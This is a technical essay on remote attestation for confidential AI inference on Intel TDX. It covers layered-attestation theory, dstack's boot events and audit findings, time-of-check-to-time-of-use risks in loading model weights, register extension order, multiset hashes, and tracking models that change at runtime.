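Boot chains have long measured lower layers first. In *Principles of Layered Attestation*, Rowe (2016) proved what this order achieves. In his model, some components can measure others, and some provide the "context" that others need to work correctly, as a kernel does for a program. An attacker can corrupt or repair any component except the root of trust at any time.

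For a component t, let D¹(t) be the components that measure t, together with their context. Let D²(t) be the components that measure the members of D¹(t), together with their context. A measurement of t is well supported if every member of D¹(t) was measured first.

Now suppose that t is corrupt, that its measurement is well supported, and that all measurements nevertheless look good. Rowe's theorem states that at least one of these must be true:

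- **Recent corruption.** The attacker corrupted a member of D¹(t) after its own measurement and before the measurement of t.
- **Deep corruption.** The attacker corrupted a member of D²(t) before the measurement of t.

The proof is short. An honest measurer with an honest context would have reported the corruption, so some member o of D¹(t) was corrupt when t passed. Something had measured o earlier. If o was sound at that point, the attacker corrupted it afterwards, which is the first case. If o was already corrupt but passed, its own measurer or that measurer's context was corrupt, which is the second.

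Take a simplified chain in which firmware f measures kernel k, the kernel measures agent a, and the agent measures weights w. The kernel is also the agent's context. This gives

D¹(w) = {a, k}

D²(w) = {k, f}

To pass off a cheaper model as the approved one, an operator must compromise the agent or kernel after it is measured but before the weights are hashed, or have compromised the kernel or firmware earlier. If the agent were measured after the weights, the operator could corrupt it weeks in advance, have it report false weights, and restore it just before it was measured.

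The first case helps less the longer the attacker has. Rowe had in mind a gateway that requests fresh measurements from a computer and gives up after a time limit. But a confidential VM measures its kernel and agent only once, at boot. If an operator loads new weights three weeks later, a "recent" corruption could have happened at any time in those three weeks.

The theorem also holds only if nobody can corrupt the root of trust, which for TDX is the processor and Intel's module. In a review of TDX 1.5, Google found a flaw that let the host take over a guest completely and four others that leaked the module's confidential memory. An attacker using the first flaw would not have needed to change any measured component.

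Another assumption is that an honest measurer can always distinguish a sound component from a corrupt one. Hashing the file is enough to do this for weights, but it does not detect an attacker exploiting a running kernel, because the kernel file on disk stays the same.

Rowe also found that good measurements can produce misleading quotes. If all components extend one register, a corrupt late component can write entries for earlier components that never ran. In his example, a corrupted virus scanner records the results that its measurers should have produced, then records a clean scan. Giving each component a register that only it can extend prevents this, but then a quote no longer shows the order of events across registers.

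He solves this by requesting a quote of the lower registers and extending it into the upper ones before the upper components record anything. He proved that the recent-or-deep guarantee then still holds if honest components extend only their latest measurement and measure again whenever something has re-measured a layer below them. He concedes that these rules would be hard to enforce in ordinary operating systems. TDX has only four runtime registers and Linux lets root extend all of them, so a guest cannot follow the scheme without further software controls.

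### What the agents refuse, and where trusted setup ends

In a container platform, an agent inside the guest receives instructions from outside, often from a host that the verifier doesn't trust. *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) compares two ways to handle this. The guest can log every instruction for the verifier to replay, much like IMA, or it can refuse any instruction that a policy doesn't allow.

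Kulke, who works on Linux at Microsoft, sees several problems with the log. Some hardware has no runtime registers, the cluster's management software adds unpredictable values, and the log is difficult to check. Confidential Containers therefore uses the same kind of Kata policy as Contrast. The policy permits particular image digests and can also allow harmless variation, such as environment variables whose names begin with `SERVICE_`.

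In this design, the Kata agent controls what may start, while the separate attestation agent extends a register when an application posts an event. The policy's hash is in a launch field, so the verifier can determine which images the guest would accept even if the runtime log is empty.

But the policy doesn't keep track of earlier requests. It can allow containers x and y but can't require x to finish before y starts, a case Kulke lists as unsolved. An AI service might use one container to download and check the weights and another to serve them. A hostile host could then start the server without running the check, so the server must not run until it finds proof that the check succeeded.

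The dstack setup program records a fixed sequence in RTMR3 before it asks the key server for the application's keys:

1. `system-preparing`, with no content.
2. `app-id`, the application's identifier.
3. `compose-hash`, the digest of the application file.
4. `instance-id`, the identifier of this particular guest.
5. `boot-mr-done`, with no content.

Setup stops if the launch field MRCONFIGID is nonzero and differs from the compose hash. Otherwise the program requests the keys, unlocks the encrypted data disk and records `system-ready`. The dstack guest agent starts later, after the containers, and lets them extend RTMR3 with their own events by calling EmitEvent.

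The event `boot-mr-done` separates the platform's events from the application's, since both are recorded in the same register. A container could emit its own event named `compose-hash`, with the digest of a better-known application as its payload, and a verifier that used the last such event in the log would accept it. No program can insert an entry before `boot-mr-done` once that event is in the register, so the verifier should accept a `compose-hash` event only if it comes before the first `boot-mr-done`. A container can add a second `boot-mr-done`, but this does not affect a verifier that stops at the first.

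The launch separator in Google's Confidential Space can serve the same purpose. A verifier can require an empty separator, which marks a successful launch, and ignore any image digest or argument that appears after it.

An inference service can use the same technique. Its measuring agent would record the weights, prompt template and tool settings, add an entry such as `artifacts-done`, and only then open the network port. User input cannot have influenced the entries made before the port opened, because no user could reach the machine yet.

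### What the dstack audit found about measurement

Two consultants examined dstack from 26 May to 13 June 2025. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* lists 14 findings, one of high and seven of medium severity. Several of these concern weak or missing links in the chain.

The high-severity finding was in the first link, the open-source firmware OVMF. OVMF comes in two versions with TDX support, and dstack used the one that treats the host as trusted. The firmware's measurement in MRTD was accurate, so a verifier who compared it with the reference value would have found no mismatch. Phala switched to the version that treats the host as hostile.

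The host also passes configuration files to the guest, and the setup program measured only some of them. It left out `.sys-config.json`, which holds addresses such as the key server's, and `.user-config`, which the application can use for its own purposes. If an AI service kept its system prompt in `.user-config`, the host could change the prompt without changing RTMR3. zkSecurity recommended measuring both files. Phala instead published its reasons for considering this unnecessary, so an operator who relies on `.user-config` should have the application hash the file and emit the hash as an event.

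Secret settings reach the guest in a file of encrypted environment variables. The encryption hides them from the host but does not show who wrote them, because the host can obtain the application's public key and encrypt its own values. The application file limits this by listing the variable names the guest will accept. If an operator lists a variable such as `MODEL_NAME`, the host can choose the model. Phala added a security guide and planned to authenticate the values.

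zkSecurity also found that the compose hash does not fix the contents of an image named by a changeable tag. It suggested that dstack refuse to run such images. Phala instead agreed to make digests a requirement in its documentation, so the verifier has to read the application file and confirm that every image has one.

The application file can contain a script that runs as root before the containers start. The guest measures this script as part of the compose hash, but the key server in dstack's default test setup ignored the hash and gave an altered application the original keys. A host could therefore add a script that leaked the keys. Phala again responded with documentation.

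The auditors also found a remote-management program, qemu-guest-agent, in the production system. A host that attaches the right virtual device can use it to run commands in the guest. Attaching the device at launch changes the measurements, but attaching it later would not. Only the lack of a free device slot prevented later attachment, which would have allowed what Rowe calls a recent corruption, one that happens after the measurement. Phala removed the program.

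Phala's own verification guide makes the stronger claim that a guest cannot be compromised if it passes all the listed checks on the firmware, operating system, application, key server and certificates. Its proof by contradiction assumes that an attacker must modify a measured component and that every such change alters a digest. This ignores unmeasured inputs, as well as attackers who exploit a bug in the running kernel or server, which alters memory but no measured file. The checks are sensible, but the guide is wrong to claim that they remove all "trust assumptions". The customer still has to trust Intel and assume that the measured software has no exploitable bugs.

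### Many pods in one guest

Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers on many machines, starts containers in groups called pods. Confidential Containers gives each pod its own virtual machine. In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, engineers at Phala and the phone maker OPPO describe dstack-capsule, which needs fewer virtual machines because it runs many pods in one TDX guest. Each pod still gets its own quote.

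The obvious method would be to extend RTMR3 with the digest of every pod that starts. The designers rejected this because pods come and go constantly. The register would keep changing, the log would grow without limit, and a verifier interested in one pod would need the history of all the others. They use RTMR3 for the platform and the quote's report data for the pod:

1. At boot, the dstack agent extends RTMR3 with its configuration, the machine's identifier and its own public key. System components that need special privileges then start.
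2. A controller triggers the "privilege fuse". The agent sets a flag that it never clears, writes a marker file, and stops extending RTMR3. The machine now refuses any new pod that asks for privileged access.
3. When a pod requests a quote, the agent asks the kernel which process is calling and which container it belongs to.
4. The agent hashes the pod's challenge, its identifier, the digest of its specification and its workload name with SHA-256, and requests a quote with the result as report data.
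5. The verifier checks the platform through the registers and recomputes the report data from its own copy of the specification.

The specification covers images, commands, environment variables and storage volumes, so for an inference server it includes a precision setting on the command line. It covers weights on an attached volume only if it also contains their digest and the container checks the weights against that digest.

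The designers started 20 pods after the fuse, and RTMR3 did not change. When a pod put another pod's identifier in its request, the agent ignored that identifier and used the identity from the kernel. A quote took about 24 milliseconds from request to response. Each idle pod added about 2 megabytes of memory, compared with about 2,075 megabytes for a pod in its own virtual machine.

The fuse is a software convention, since TDX has no command that freezes a register. The test shows that the agent made no further extensions, but it can't show that the agent was unable to make them. Forged report data is a bigger risk, because a program with root access to the guest could request a quote directly and put any pod's identity in the report data, and RTMR3 would still have the expected value. The designers acknowledge that their scheme relies on the agent to prevent this, and that a shared guest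 exposes more pods to a single break-in. A verifier also learns nothing about the other pods in the guest.

The paper argues that Confidential Containers attests only the operating system and cannot identify the container. This seems too strong, because a guest with the kind of policy Kulke describes ties the permitted image digests to the hardware's launch values.

### Checking a file and then loading it

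Suppose every link up to the measuring agent is sound. The agent hashes `model.safetensors`, finds the approved digest, extends RTMR3 and tells the server to start. The server then opens the file by its path. Let b(t) be the contents of the file at time t, and h the approved digest. The agent has established

H(b(t_check)) = h

but the verifier wants to know whether

H(b(t_load)) = h

The digest in RTMR3 identifies the model that the server loaded only if the file did not change between measurement and loading. Programmers call this risk a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. As in the SEV-SNP manifest example, the host can return different bytes from an ordinary disk on the second read. Another program in the guest can also replace the weights if they are in a writable directory. In either case, RTMR3 would contain the expected digest even though the server had loaded a different model.

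In Python, the difference can be a single line. The function `extend_register` stands for whatever the platform provides:

```
# Checks the file, then opens the path again
check_digest(open(path, "rb").read(), approved)
extend_register(approved)
weights = safetensors.torch.load_file(path)

# Uses the bytes that it checked
data = open(path, "rb").read()
check_digest(data, approved)
extend_register(approved)
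weights = safetensors.torch.load(data)
```

If the server memory-maps a model file, the gap between hashing the file and reading it can last as long as the server runs. Linux reads a mapped file in pieces as the program needs them. If memory runs short, it can discard unmodified pieces and read them from the disk again later. A host could then change part of a model hours after the agent hashed it.

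### The experiment on private LoRA inference

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested the effect of this gap on TDX hardware. They built a service for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the base model unchanged and trains only an adapter. A cloud company runs the machine, a second party owns a secret adapter, and a client has private text. The owner checks a quote from the guest before sending the adapter's decryption key, and the client checks one before sending the text.

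The base model is Qwen3-0.6B, a small public model whose files take up about 393 megabytes in compressed form. The adapter extracts hotel and restaurant bookings from dialogues. The application and its files are in a read-only image inside the initrd, so the boot measurements cover them. The report data ties each quote to the verifier's challenge, the service's network key, the role of the party asking, and a hash of the boot log.

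One study compared two loaders that make the same digest checks. The verified-bytes loader reads each file into memory, hashes it, and builds the model from that same memory. It also rejects the model if the set of file names differs from the set in the manifest. The path loader checks the files and then lets the inference library open them again by name.

The main test used 96 fresh processes in 12 matched blocks. The researchers kept the base model in a writable directory and replaced its weights file at different moments.

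| When the file changed | Verified-bytes loader | Path loader |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Same output as the path loader in all 180 pairs | Same output as the verified-bytes loader |
| Before the check | Refused to load | Refused to load |
| After the check, before loading | All 180 outputs unchanged | All 180 outputs changed |

None of the 24 processes in the second row answered a request. The third row isolates the gap, because both loaders had approved the same bytes and only the path loader read the disk again. The 180 outputs come from 12 blocks of processes, so they are not 180 separate attacks. But the mechanism is deterministic, and the outcome was the same every time.

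Li and colleagues then ran both loaders in a guest with a read-only image. The loaders gave identical outputs in all 144 pairs, and the system refused all 24 attempts by the service's account to write to the files. Reopening the path is therefore harmless if it cannot lead to different bytes.

**Tampered boots.** The test included three boots of the normal image and two of altered versions. One alteration changed the application but kept the name it reported, and the other changed the boot parameters. The verifiers accepted the three normal boots and rejected both altered ones because their measurements did not match, before anyone sent a key or any text. Keeping the name did not help because the verifiers use it only to look up the expected measurements.

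The cloud provider's TDX platform was out of date, and a strict policy rejected all six quotes the researchers submitted, so they relaxed the policy to get these results. In practice, an adapter owner would have to either trust a platform with known weaknesses or refuse the service.

**Loading times.** In 12 separate boots, the service took a median of 6.173 seconds to become ready with the verified-bytes loader and 5.619 seconds with the path loader. On average, the verified-bytes loader took 1.08 times as long, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.90 to 1.30. Since this interval includes 1, the experiment does not establish that the safer verified-bytes loader is slower. The results are also of little use for predicting loading times for a model a thousand times larger, where hashing alone takes minutes and the guest may not have room for a second copy of the weights.

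Once the model was loaded, the service answered requests about 0.9 per cent more slowly than the same model running directly in the same guest. Both runs were under TDX, so this figure leaves out the overhead of TDX itself. The two produced identical text for all 400 test dialogues.

A correct digest does not show that the server applied the adapter. LoRA multiplies the adapter's contribution by a scaling factor, and a server that sets the factor to zero behaves like the base model. Li and colleagues found that outputs with a zero factor matched those without an adapter in all 144 pairs, and differed from those with the adapter switched on in all 144. A verifier therefore needs the scaling factor to be in a measured file and the server to accept it only from that file.

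### A rule for loading weights

The experiment supports hashing the bytes that the server will use, or making their source unchangeable before hashing it. The best method depends on where the weights come from.

| Source of the weights | Safe method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disk or download under the host's control | Copy into guest memory, hash the copy and load from it | Memory, and hashing at every start |
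| Disk with a measured dm-verity root hash | Load by path, since the kernel checks every block | A new root hash for each release |
| Read-only files inside the measured image | Load by path | A new image for each release |
| Writable directory in the guest | Load from the hashed bytes, or remove all write access before hashing | Control over every program that runs as root |

The agent can measure a large model without holding a complete second copy in memory. It can first extend the register with the digest of the manifest, then read one shard at a time, check it against the manifest, pass those same bytes to the server and free the memory. If a shard doesn't match, the agent stops the server before it answers any request. The register then holds the manifest digest of a model that never ran, but no customer receives an answer attributed to that model.

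Some published designs follow the rule only under certain conditions. The loader in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* checks downloaded files before vLLM opens them, which is safe only if no other program can write to the download directory and the host cannot change the underlying disk. A customer has to check for both conditions in the source code or the measured disk settings, because the register value is the same either way.

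## Extension order and register values that cannot be predicted (2024–2026)

A measuring agent that hashes each shard before the server uses it also has to extend a register, and the order of the extensions affects the result. Suppose a model has 30 shards. Several threads hash them in parallel, and each thread extends RTMR3 as soon as it finishes a shard. The shards can finish in

30! = 30 × 29 × … × 2 × 1 ≈ 2.65 × 10³²

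different orders. Barring hash collisions, each order gives a different register value for the same model. A computer that tested a trillion orders a second would need about eight trillion years to try them all.

A loader with fewer threads can produce fewer orders. If w threads take shards from a queue in numerical order, only w shards are in progress at a time, so the next to finish must be one of those. The number of possible orders for 30 shards is then w^(30−w) × w!. This gives about 537 million orders for two threads, which a verifier could search, but about 1.08 × 10¹⁷ for four.

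A verifier with a complete event log doesn't need to search for the extension order, because the log gives it. An unpredictable order is a problem when someone needs the register value in advance. For example, a publisher cannot list a reference value for RTMR3. If a service encrypts its stored data with a key that the TDX module derives from RTMR3, the key will probably change at the next start, and the service will then be unable to read the data.

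### Why the order changes

Threads finish in an order that depends on shard sizes, disk or network speed, and whatever else the machine is doing. A model's last shard is often smaller than the others, so it can finish before shards that started earlier. A Python loader that collects results with `as_completed` receives them in the order the threads finish.

Even a single-threaded loader can read files in a different order from one run to another. Python's `os.listdir` returns file names in no guaranteed order, so a loader that doesn't sort them may read the same files in a different order on another machine. A loader that keeps the names in a Python set can get a new order every time the program starts.

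The order of entries in Linux IMA's log can also change between boots. In 2007, Till Bentz reported on the linux-ima-user mailing list that he had booted a Dell desktop three times and found a different order each time. Reiner Sailer, one of IMA's designers, suspected that the kernel's support for multiple processors was the cause. He said the order "does not really matter", since it only reflects when the system loads modules and programs. Bentz replied that the final hash would change too, so he would have to check every entry separately. When he limited Linux to one processor, the first 77 entries seemed to stay the same.

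The question returned in 2023, when developers discussed a plan to save IMA's log in parts. The plan was meant to let services keep using sealing, in which a TPM encrypts a secret and releases it only when chosen PCRs have specified values. Goldman (2023), in *[RFC] IMA Log Snapshotting Design Proposal* objected that sealing to IMA's register is futile because Linux starts programs in parallel, and two events in an unpredictable order are enough to make it fail. Firmware does not have this problem because its specification requires repeatable values.

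Tushar Sugandhi, who defended the plan, was thinking of secrets that a service seals after the machine has started and settled. If the register changes, the machine sends the new value to the service and tries again. Goldman doubted that a retry would help, since only a reboot can undo a wrong extension. A retry can work if the service reseals the secret to the new value, but the service then needs the log to check whether that value is acceptable.

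Dr. Greg (2023), in *[RFC] IMA Log Snapshotting Design Proposal*, described another cause of variation. Computing a file's digest on first use takes the kernel longer than reading it from a cache later, and this difference can reorder the events. Dr. Greg was developing TSEM, a Linux security module that computes one "security state" value that does not depend on the order of events. A verifier would have to judge only that one signed value.

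### dstack's ten boot events

A register's value can be unpredictable even when one program makes all the entries in a fixed order. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026) lists ten events that dstack records in RTMR3 while a guest starts.

| | Event | Payload | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `system-preparing` | Empty | Nothing |
| 2 | `app-id` | The application's 20-byte identifier | A different application |
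| 3 | `compose-hash` | SHA-256 digest of the application file | Any edit to the file |
| 4 | `instance-id` | Digest of a random seed and the application's identifier | A new instance of the guest |
| 5 | `boot-mr-done` | Empty | Nothing |
| 6 | `mr-kms` | Measurement of the key server that answered | A connection to a different key server |
| 7 | `os-image-hash` | Digest of the operating system image, as supplied by the key server | A new operating system image |
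| 8 | `key-provider` | Type and identity of the key service | A different key service |
| 9 | `storage-fs` | The data disk's file system, zfs or ext4 | A different disk setting |
| 10 | `system-ready` | Empty | Nothing |

When a guest starts, it probes several key servers, connects to one and records that server's measurement as the sixth event. If a different server answers at the next boot, the sixth digest changes, and RTMR3 differs from that event on, even though the operator has changed nothing.

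Phala treats `mr-kms` as the only unstable event, but `instance-id` also differs between guests, because each guest generates a random seed at its first boot and saves it. Two copies of the same application therefore have different RTMR3 values unless the application file turns the identifier off. With 50 copies and 3 possible key-server measurements, RTMR3 could have 150 values after a normal boot. Sorting the events would not help, because their contents differ.

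### Replaying the log and judging the entries

There are several ways to deal with unpredictable values. The table compares the ones that apply to a model's shards.

| Method | Is the register value known in advance? | What a successful check shows | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the log and compare its entries as a set | No | The agent measured exactly these shards, in the order logged | Every verifier needs the log |
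| Hash in parallel and extend in sorted order | Yes | The agent measured exactly these shards | A slow shard holds up later ones |
| Extend once, with the digest of a sorted manifest or a Merkle root | Yes | The agent committed to exactly this list | The register has no entry for each shard |
| Extend once, with a hash that ignores order | Yes, if the agent reads each item a known number of times | The agent read the expected items the expected number of times | Slow, and the running result is in ordinary memory |

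Bentz wanted to avoid the first method. According to Intel, its verification service, Trust Authority, uses this method on IMA's log. It replays the log against the PCR and, if the values match, applies a policy to the entries.

The policy has to require the digests of all the weights shards of one approved model, each exactly once, and no other weights entries. Checking only that each digest is on a list of approved shards is too weak. If a verifier has approved two models of 30 shards each, a server could load 29 shards of one and one shard of the other, and every digest would be on the list, although nobody had tested the combination.

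This method reveals the most about what the guest did, but only if the verifier replays the log. Phala's instructions for checking a deployed application leave the replay out of "basic verification". The sample code reads `compose-hash` from the log and the report data from a field sent beside the quote, then asks a Phala service whether the quote's signature is valid. It never compares the log or the report data with the values inside the quote, so an operator could send a genuine quote from another TDX guest with an invented log.

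The instructions recommend replay only for advanced verification, but every customer who reads entries from the log should do it. They also name only three of the ten boot events, `compose-hash`, `instance-id` and `key-provider`. A verifier that extended its simulated register with only those three would reject every honest guest that had recorded all ten.

### Sorting the shards

To make the register value predictable, the agent can extend the register in the order of the file names, while threads hash the shards in any order. The agent holds back the digest of shard 5 until it has recorded shards 1 to 4. The server should not use a shard before the agent has recorded it, so if shard 1 comes from a slow disk, it delays all the others. Another program that shares RTMR3 could make an entry between two shards, so the agent has to lock the register for the whole sequence.

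It is simpler to extend the register once, with the digest of a sorted manifest. On Linux, these commands create one:

```
printf '%s\0' *.safetensors | xargs -0 -n 1 -P 8 sha384sum | LC_ALL=C sort -k 2 > manifest.txt
sha384sum manifest.txt
```

The first command hashes up to eight shards at a time and sorts the results by file name. The setting `LC_ALL=C` makes `sort` compare the raw bytes of the names, so that machines with different language settings produce the same order. The second command gives the value for the register.

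If the publisher has already released a manifest, the agent can record the manifest's digest before it reads any shard. Threads can then check the shards against the manifest in any order, and the server can use each shard as soon as it passes. The register value no longer depends on the number of threads or which one finishes first. The verifier still has to confirm from the agent's source code that the agent checks every shard.

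A Merkle root can take the place of the manifest's digest. The agent divides the model into pieces and computes

leaf = H(0 ‖ index ‖ piece)

parent = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

until one digest remains. The index fixes each piece's position. The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from presenting the two halves of a parent's input as a piece of the model. Threads can build different branches at the same time without affecting the root.

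The operator can show that one shard of 30 belongs to the model by sending at most five neighbouring digests, or 240 bytes with SHA-384. A manifest of 30 lines is a few kilobytes, so the saving is small. The saving is larger when a server streams its weights from remote storage. A 400-gigabyte model divided into pieces of one mebibyte (1,048,576 bytes) has about 381,000 pieces. A full list of their digests takes about 18 megabytes, whereas the proof for one piece takes 912 bytes. The server can check each piece on arrival while keeping only the root.

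### A hash that ignores order

A program cannot finish sorting digests until it has all of them. This is awkward in training, when a dataset may be too large for protected memory. The training program reads records from disk in random order and has to hash each one as it reads it, because a hostile host can change the disk at any moment. A hash chain over the records would therefore depend on the random order.

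Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, propose a multiset hash for this case. A multiset is an unordered collection in which items can repeat. Their construction, which comes from earlier cryptographic work, is

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b) in GF(q)

Here M is the multiset and M_b is the number of times item b occurs in it. The function h maps each item to a random-looking element of GF(q), a finite field with q elements. If q is prime, multiplying in this field means multiplying whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by q. Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, the hash doesn't depend on the order of the items.

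Take q = 101 and three records with h(A) = 7, h(B) = 20 and h(C) = 45. If the program reads them in the order A, B, C, the calculation is

7 × 20 = 140, remainder 39

39 × 45 = 1,755, remainder 38

In the order C, A, B it is

45 × 7 = 315, remainder 12

12 × 20 = 240, remainder 38

Reading B a second time would change 38 to 53, so the repetition can be detected. Combining the digests with XOR (adding them bit by bit without carrying) would also ignore order, but the two digests of a record read twice would cancel out.

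Each thread can keep its own product, and the program can multiply them together at the end. If training reads the whole dataset three times, the result is 38³, which leaves a remainder of 29, so the verifier has to know the number of passes. If training stops partway through a pass, the result depends on which records the program had read, and nobody can predict it.

A prime as small as 101 offers no security. An attacker who changed A could try about a hundred versions of an extra record until the product was 38 again. Real use needs a very large prime, and the security depends on how hard it is to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent that turns one given field element into another. With a prime of 2,048 bits, the result is 256 bytes long, and an agent would have to hash it to 48 bytes before extending a TDX register with it.

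Ignoring order lets the host swap records without changing the product. Suppose the training program asks for record 1 and the host supplies B, then the program asks for record 2 and the host supplies A. The program has read the same three records, so the product is still 38, but the host has chosen the order in which the model sees them. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that this can affect properties of the model such as fairness.

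They therefore hash each record together with the index that the program requested. Suppose that h(A ‖ 1) = 7, h(B ‖ 2) = 20 and h(C ‖ 3) = 45, so an honest run still gives 38 in any order. After the swap, the program computes h(B ‖ 1) and h(A ‖ 2) instead. If these are 64 and 11, the product is

64 × 11 × 45 = 31,680, remainder 67

and the verifier detects the change. The index needs a fixed length, to avoid the ambiguity that joined fields can cause in dstack's log format. Adding the index also matters for weights if a server requests numbered slices of one large matrix, since swapped slices would produce a different model.

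A dataset's publisher may have released only an ordinary hash of the dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues provide a separate operation that computes both its ordinary hash and its multiset hash and attests to them together. A verifier can then match the multiset hash to the published dataset.

Unlike a register, a multiset hash allows items to be removed. Until the agent extends a register with the result, the running product is in ordinary guest memory, where an intruder in the guest can remove an item by division. In the example, multiplying 38 by 96 has the same effect as dividing by 20 and leaves 12, the product for A and C alone, as if the program had never read B.

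The method is also slow, and it lengthened one test job from 332 to 577 minutes. For 30 shards, a sorted manifest gives the same assurance with ordinary hashes, so the multiset hash is worth considering only for data that a program must check as it arrives in an unpredictable order.

### Moving the application's identity to MRCONFIGID

None of these methods makes dstack's RTMR3 predictable, because its entries differ from boot to boot. Phala therefore puts the application's identity in MRCONFIGID, one of TDX's 48-byte launch fields.

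An application's hash goes in MROWNERCONFIG, the field for the owner's workload, under the convention in the Linux kernel documentation, but the TDX module does not enforce this. According to an older Phala page, MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG are usually zero in dstack deployments, and dstack images before version 0.5.2 did leave MRCONFIGID at zero.

dstack now uses two layouts.

| Bytes | Format 1, without a fixed key service | Format 2, with a key service |
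|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1–32 | The compose hash | A hash of the compose hash, application identifier, key provider type and key provider identity |
| 33–47 | Zeros | Zeros |

In format 2, the compose hash takes 32 bytes, the application identifier 20 bytes and the provider type 1 byte. The type is 0 for no provider, 1 for a local SGX enclave, 2 for a key service and 3 for a TPM. Only the last item, the provider's identity, varies in length, so different settings cannot produce the same joined string.

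A key service's identity is its root public key. RTMR3 records the measurement of the individual server that answered, whereas MRCONFIGID covers only this root key, so its value is the same whichever server responds. MRCONFIGID also leaves out the instance identifier, so all copies of an application with the same settings share one reference value. On SEV-SNP, Lit Protocol, a key-management network, gets a similar result by putting the hash of an identity document in host data.

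Phala's tutorial names Keccak-256 as the hash in format 2, but its Python code calls `hashlib.sha3_256`. The two functions share the same core but pad their input differently, so their results are unrelated. For an empty input, Keccak-256 gives a digest beginning c5d24601, and SHA3-256 gives one beginning a7ffc6f8. The source code of dstack's SDK lists them as separate algorithms. A developer can find out which one applies by checking the dstack code that fills in the field, or by computing both hashes for a guest with known settings and seeing which one matches its quote. A verifier that uses the wrong function will reject every honest guest in format 2.

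The tutorial's complete example verifies the quote's signature and compares MRCONFIGID with the reference value, but it does not check MRTD or RTMR0 to RTMR2. Before relying on MRCONFIGID, the verifier must confirm that the unmodified dstack system started because, as with SEV-SNP's host data, a matching value proves nothing unless measured guest software checks it.

The tutorial's other function takes the format number from the quote. If the host chose format 1, the function checks only the compose hash, not the key provider, so a verifier that expects a particular key service should accept only format 2. If the field is all zeros, the function falls back to RTMR3, and the verifier needs the log again.

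The customer also needs a trustworthy compose hash. Developers who supply their own start-up script can compute it locally, and others can get it from Phala's service. Unless the customer also obtains the application file, reads it and hashes it, the operator in effect chooses the reference value. The tutorial's code sorts only the outermost keys of the file before hashing, so reordering the keys inside a nested object still changes the hash.

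For an AI service, the application file could contain the digest of a sorted weights manifest. The compose hash would then cover the manifest, and a loader in the guest could check the shards in any order. A customer could compute the expected MRCONFIGID before the guest existed. Each new model would need a new application file and a new guest.

MRCONFIGID shows only which configuration the host assigned at launch. The RTMR3 log also identifies the instance, the operating system image, the file system and the key server that answered, and it shows whether start-up finished and which events applications added later. If a key server turned out to be compromised, an auditor could search saved quotes and logs for its measurement in `mr-kms` to find the guests that had received keys from it. Saved MRCONFIGID values could not identify those guests, because the values would be the same whichever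 key server a guest had used.

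## Models that change after they are measured (2024–2026)

A launch field such as MRCONFIGID suits a guest that serves one configuration until it shuts down. But many AI services change while the guest runs, as the operator loads and drops adapters, switches models to follow demand, and edits an agent's tools. Software can extend a runtime register with each change, but the register's value then depends on everything ever extended into it, including models the server dropped weeks ago. The register therefore records past events, whereas a customer usually wants to know what the server is using now. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public-review draft from a US non-profit research organization, also treats an application's static identity and its run-time behaviour as separate layers of evidence.

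### Seven entries from one guest

Suppose a measuring agent in a TDX guest writes JSON lines like those in the earlier example, using a new schema version that adds adapters and an `op` field for the operation. The server starts with model A, an adapter and a tool list. The operator then replaces the adapter, unloads A, loads B and edits the tool list. Without the `schema` field, and with line numbers added for reference, the log is:

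```
1 {"digest":"b19d…44e0","kind":"weights","name":"A","op":"load"}
2 {"digest":"3fa8…c027","kind":"adapter","name":"support","op":"load"}
3 {"digest":"f45c…9e37","kind":"tools","name":"agent","op":"set"}
4 {"digest":"91d6…5be4","kind":"adapter","name":"support","op":"replace"}
5 {"digest":"b19d…44e0","kind":"weights","name":"A","op":"unload"}
6 {"digest":"c70a…82f3","kind":"weights","name":"B","op":"load"}
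7 {"digest":"2e4b…d915","kind":"tools","name":"agent","op":"set"}
```

If the replay matches RTMR3, software in the guest has made exactly these extensions, in this order, since the guest started. Concluding anything about the model also requires trusting the agent.

| After line | Conclusion from the replay alone | Further conclusion if the agent records every change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some program recorded A's digest | The server has loaded A |
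| 2 | Some program then recorded an adapter's digest | The server can use A with or without this adapter |
| 3 | Some program recorded a tool list | The agent can call only the tools on this list |
| 4 | A second adapter's digest follows the first | Only the second adapter is available |
| 5 | Some program made an entry that A was gone | The server has no model |
| 6 | Some program recorded B's digest | The server has B alone, with no adapter |
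| 7 | A second tool list follows the first | B runs with the new tools |

Linux IMA records the files that programs open but not when programs stop using them. If this agent also recorded only loads, without line 5 or the `op` fields, nine combinations of weights and adapters would fit the log. Assuming the adapters work only with A, the server could have A, with or without B, and neither adapter, either one or both, which makes eight combinations. The ninth is B alone.

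If B is cheaper than A, line 6 is strong evidence that the server loaded B, because an operator has little reason to record a cheaper model that the server never loaded. An unload entry is weaker evidence because it usually helps the operator and no artifact supports it. A verifier that approves only A and doesn't trust the agent must reject this guest from line 6 onward, even if the operator later unloads B and reloads A. A verifier that trusts the agent can accept the guest again after the reload.

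The agent should record a load before the new weights can answer a request, and an unload only after the server has released the old ones. If the agent crashes between the two steps of either operation, the log lists an extra model rather than omitting one in use.

Neither verifier can use the register to rule out unrecorded events. If a program loads a third model without informing the agent, replaying the seven lines still gives the register's value. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit a bug in a machine-learning library to make an unrecorded change, either by replacing the weights after they are measured or by sending requests to a smaller model already in the guest.

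### How inference servers change models

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, part of the inference server's documentation, describes several ways to add an adapter without a restart. An operator can post a name and a path to the server's `/v1/load_lora_adapter` address. With the option `load_inplace`, the server replaces an existing adapter and keeps its name, so a log of names alone would miss the change. A plugin called a resolver can also load an adapter the first time a user's request names it, from a local directory or a list of repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the server measures each such load, outside users can cause entries in RTMR3.

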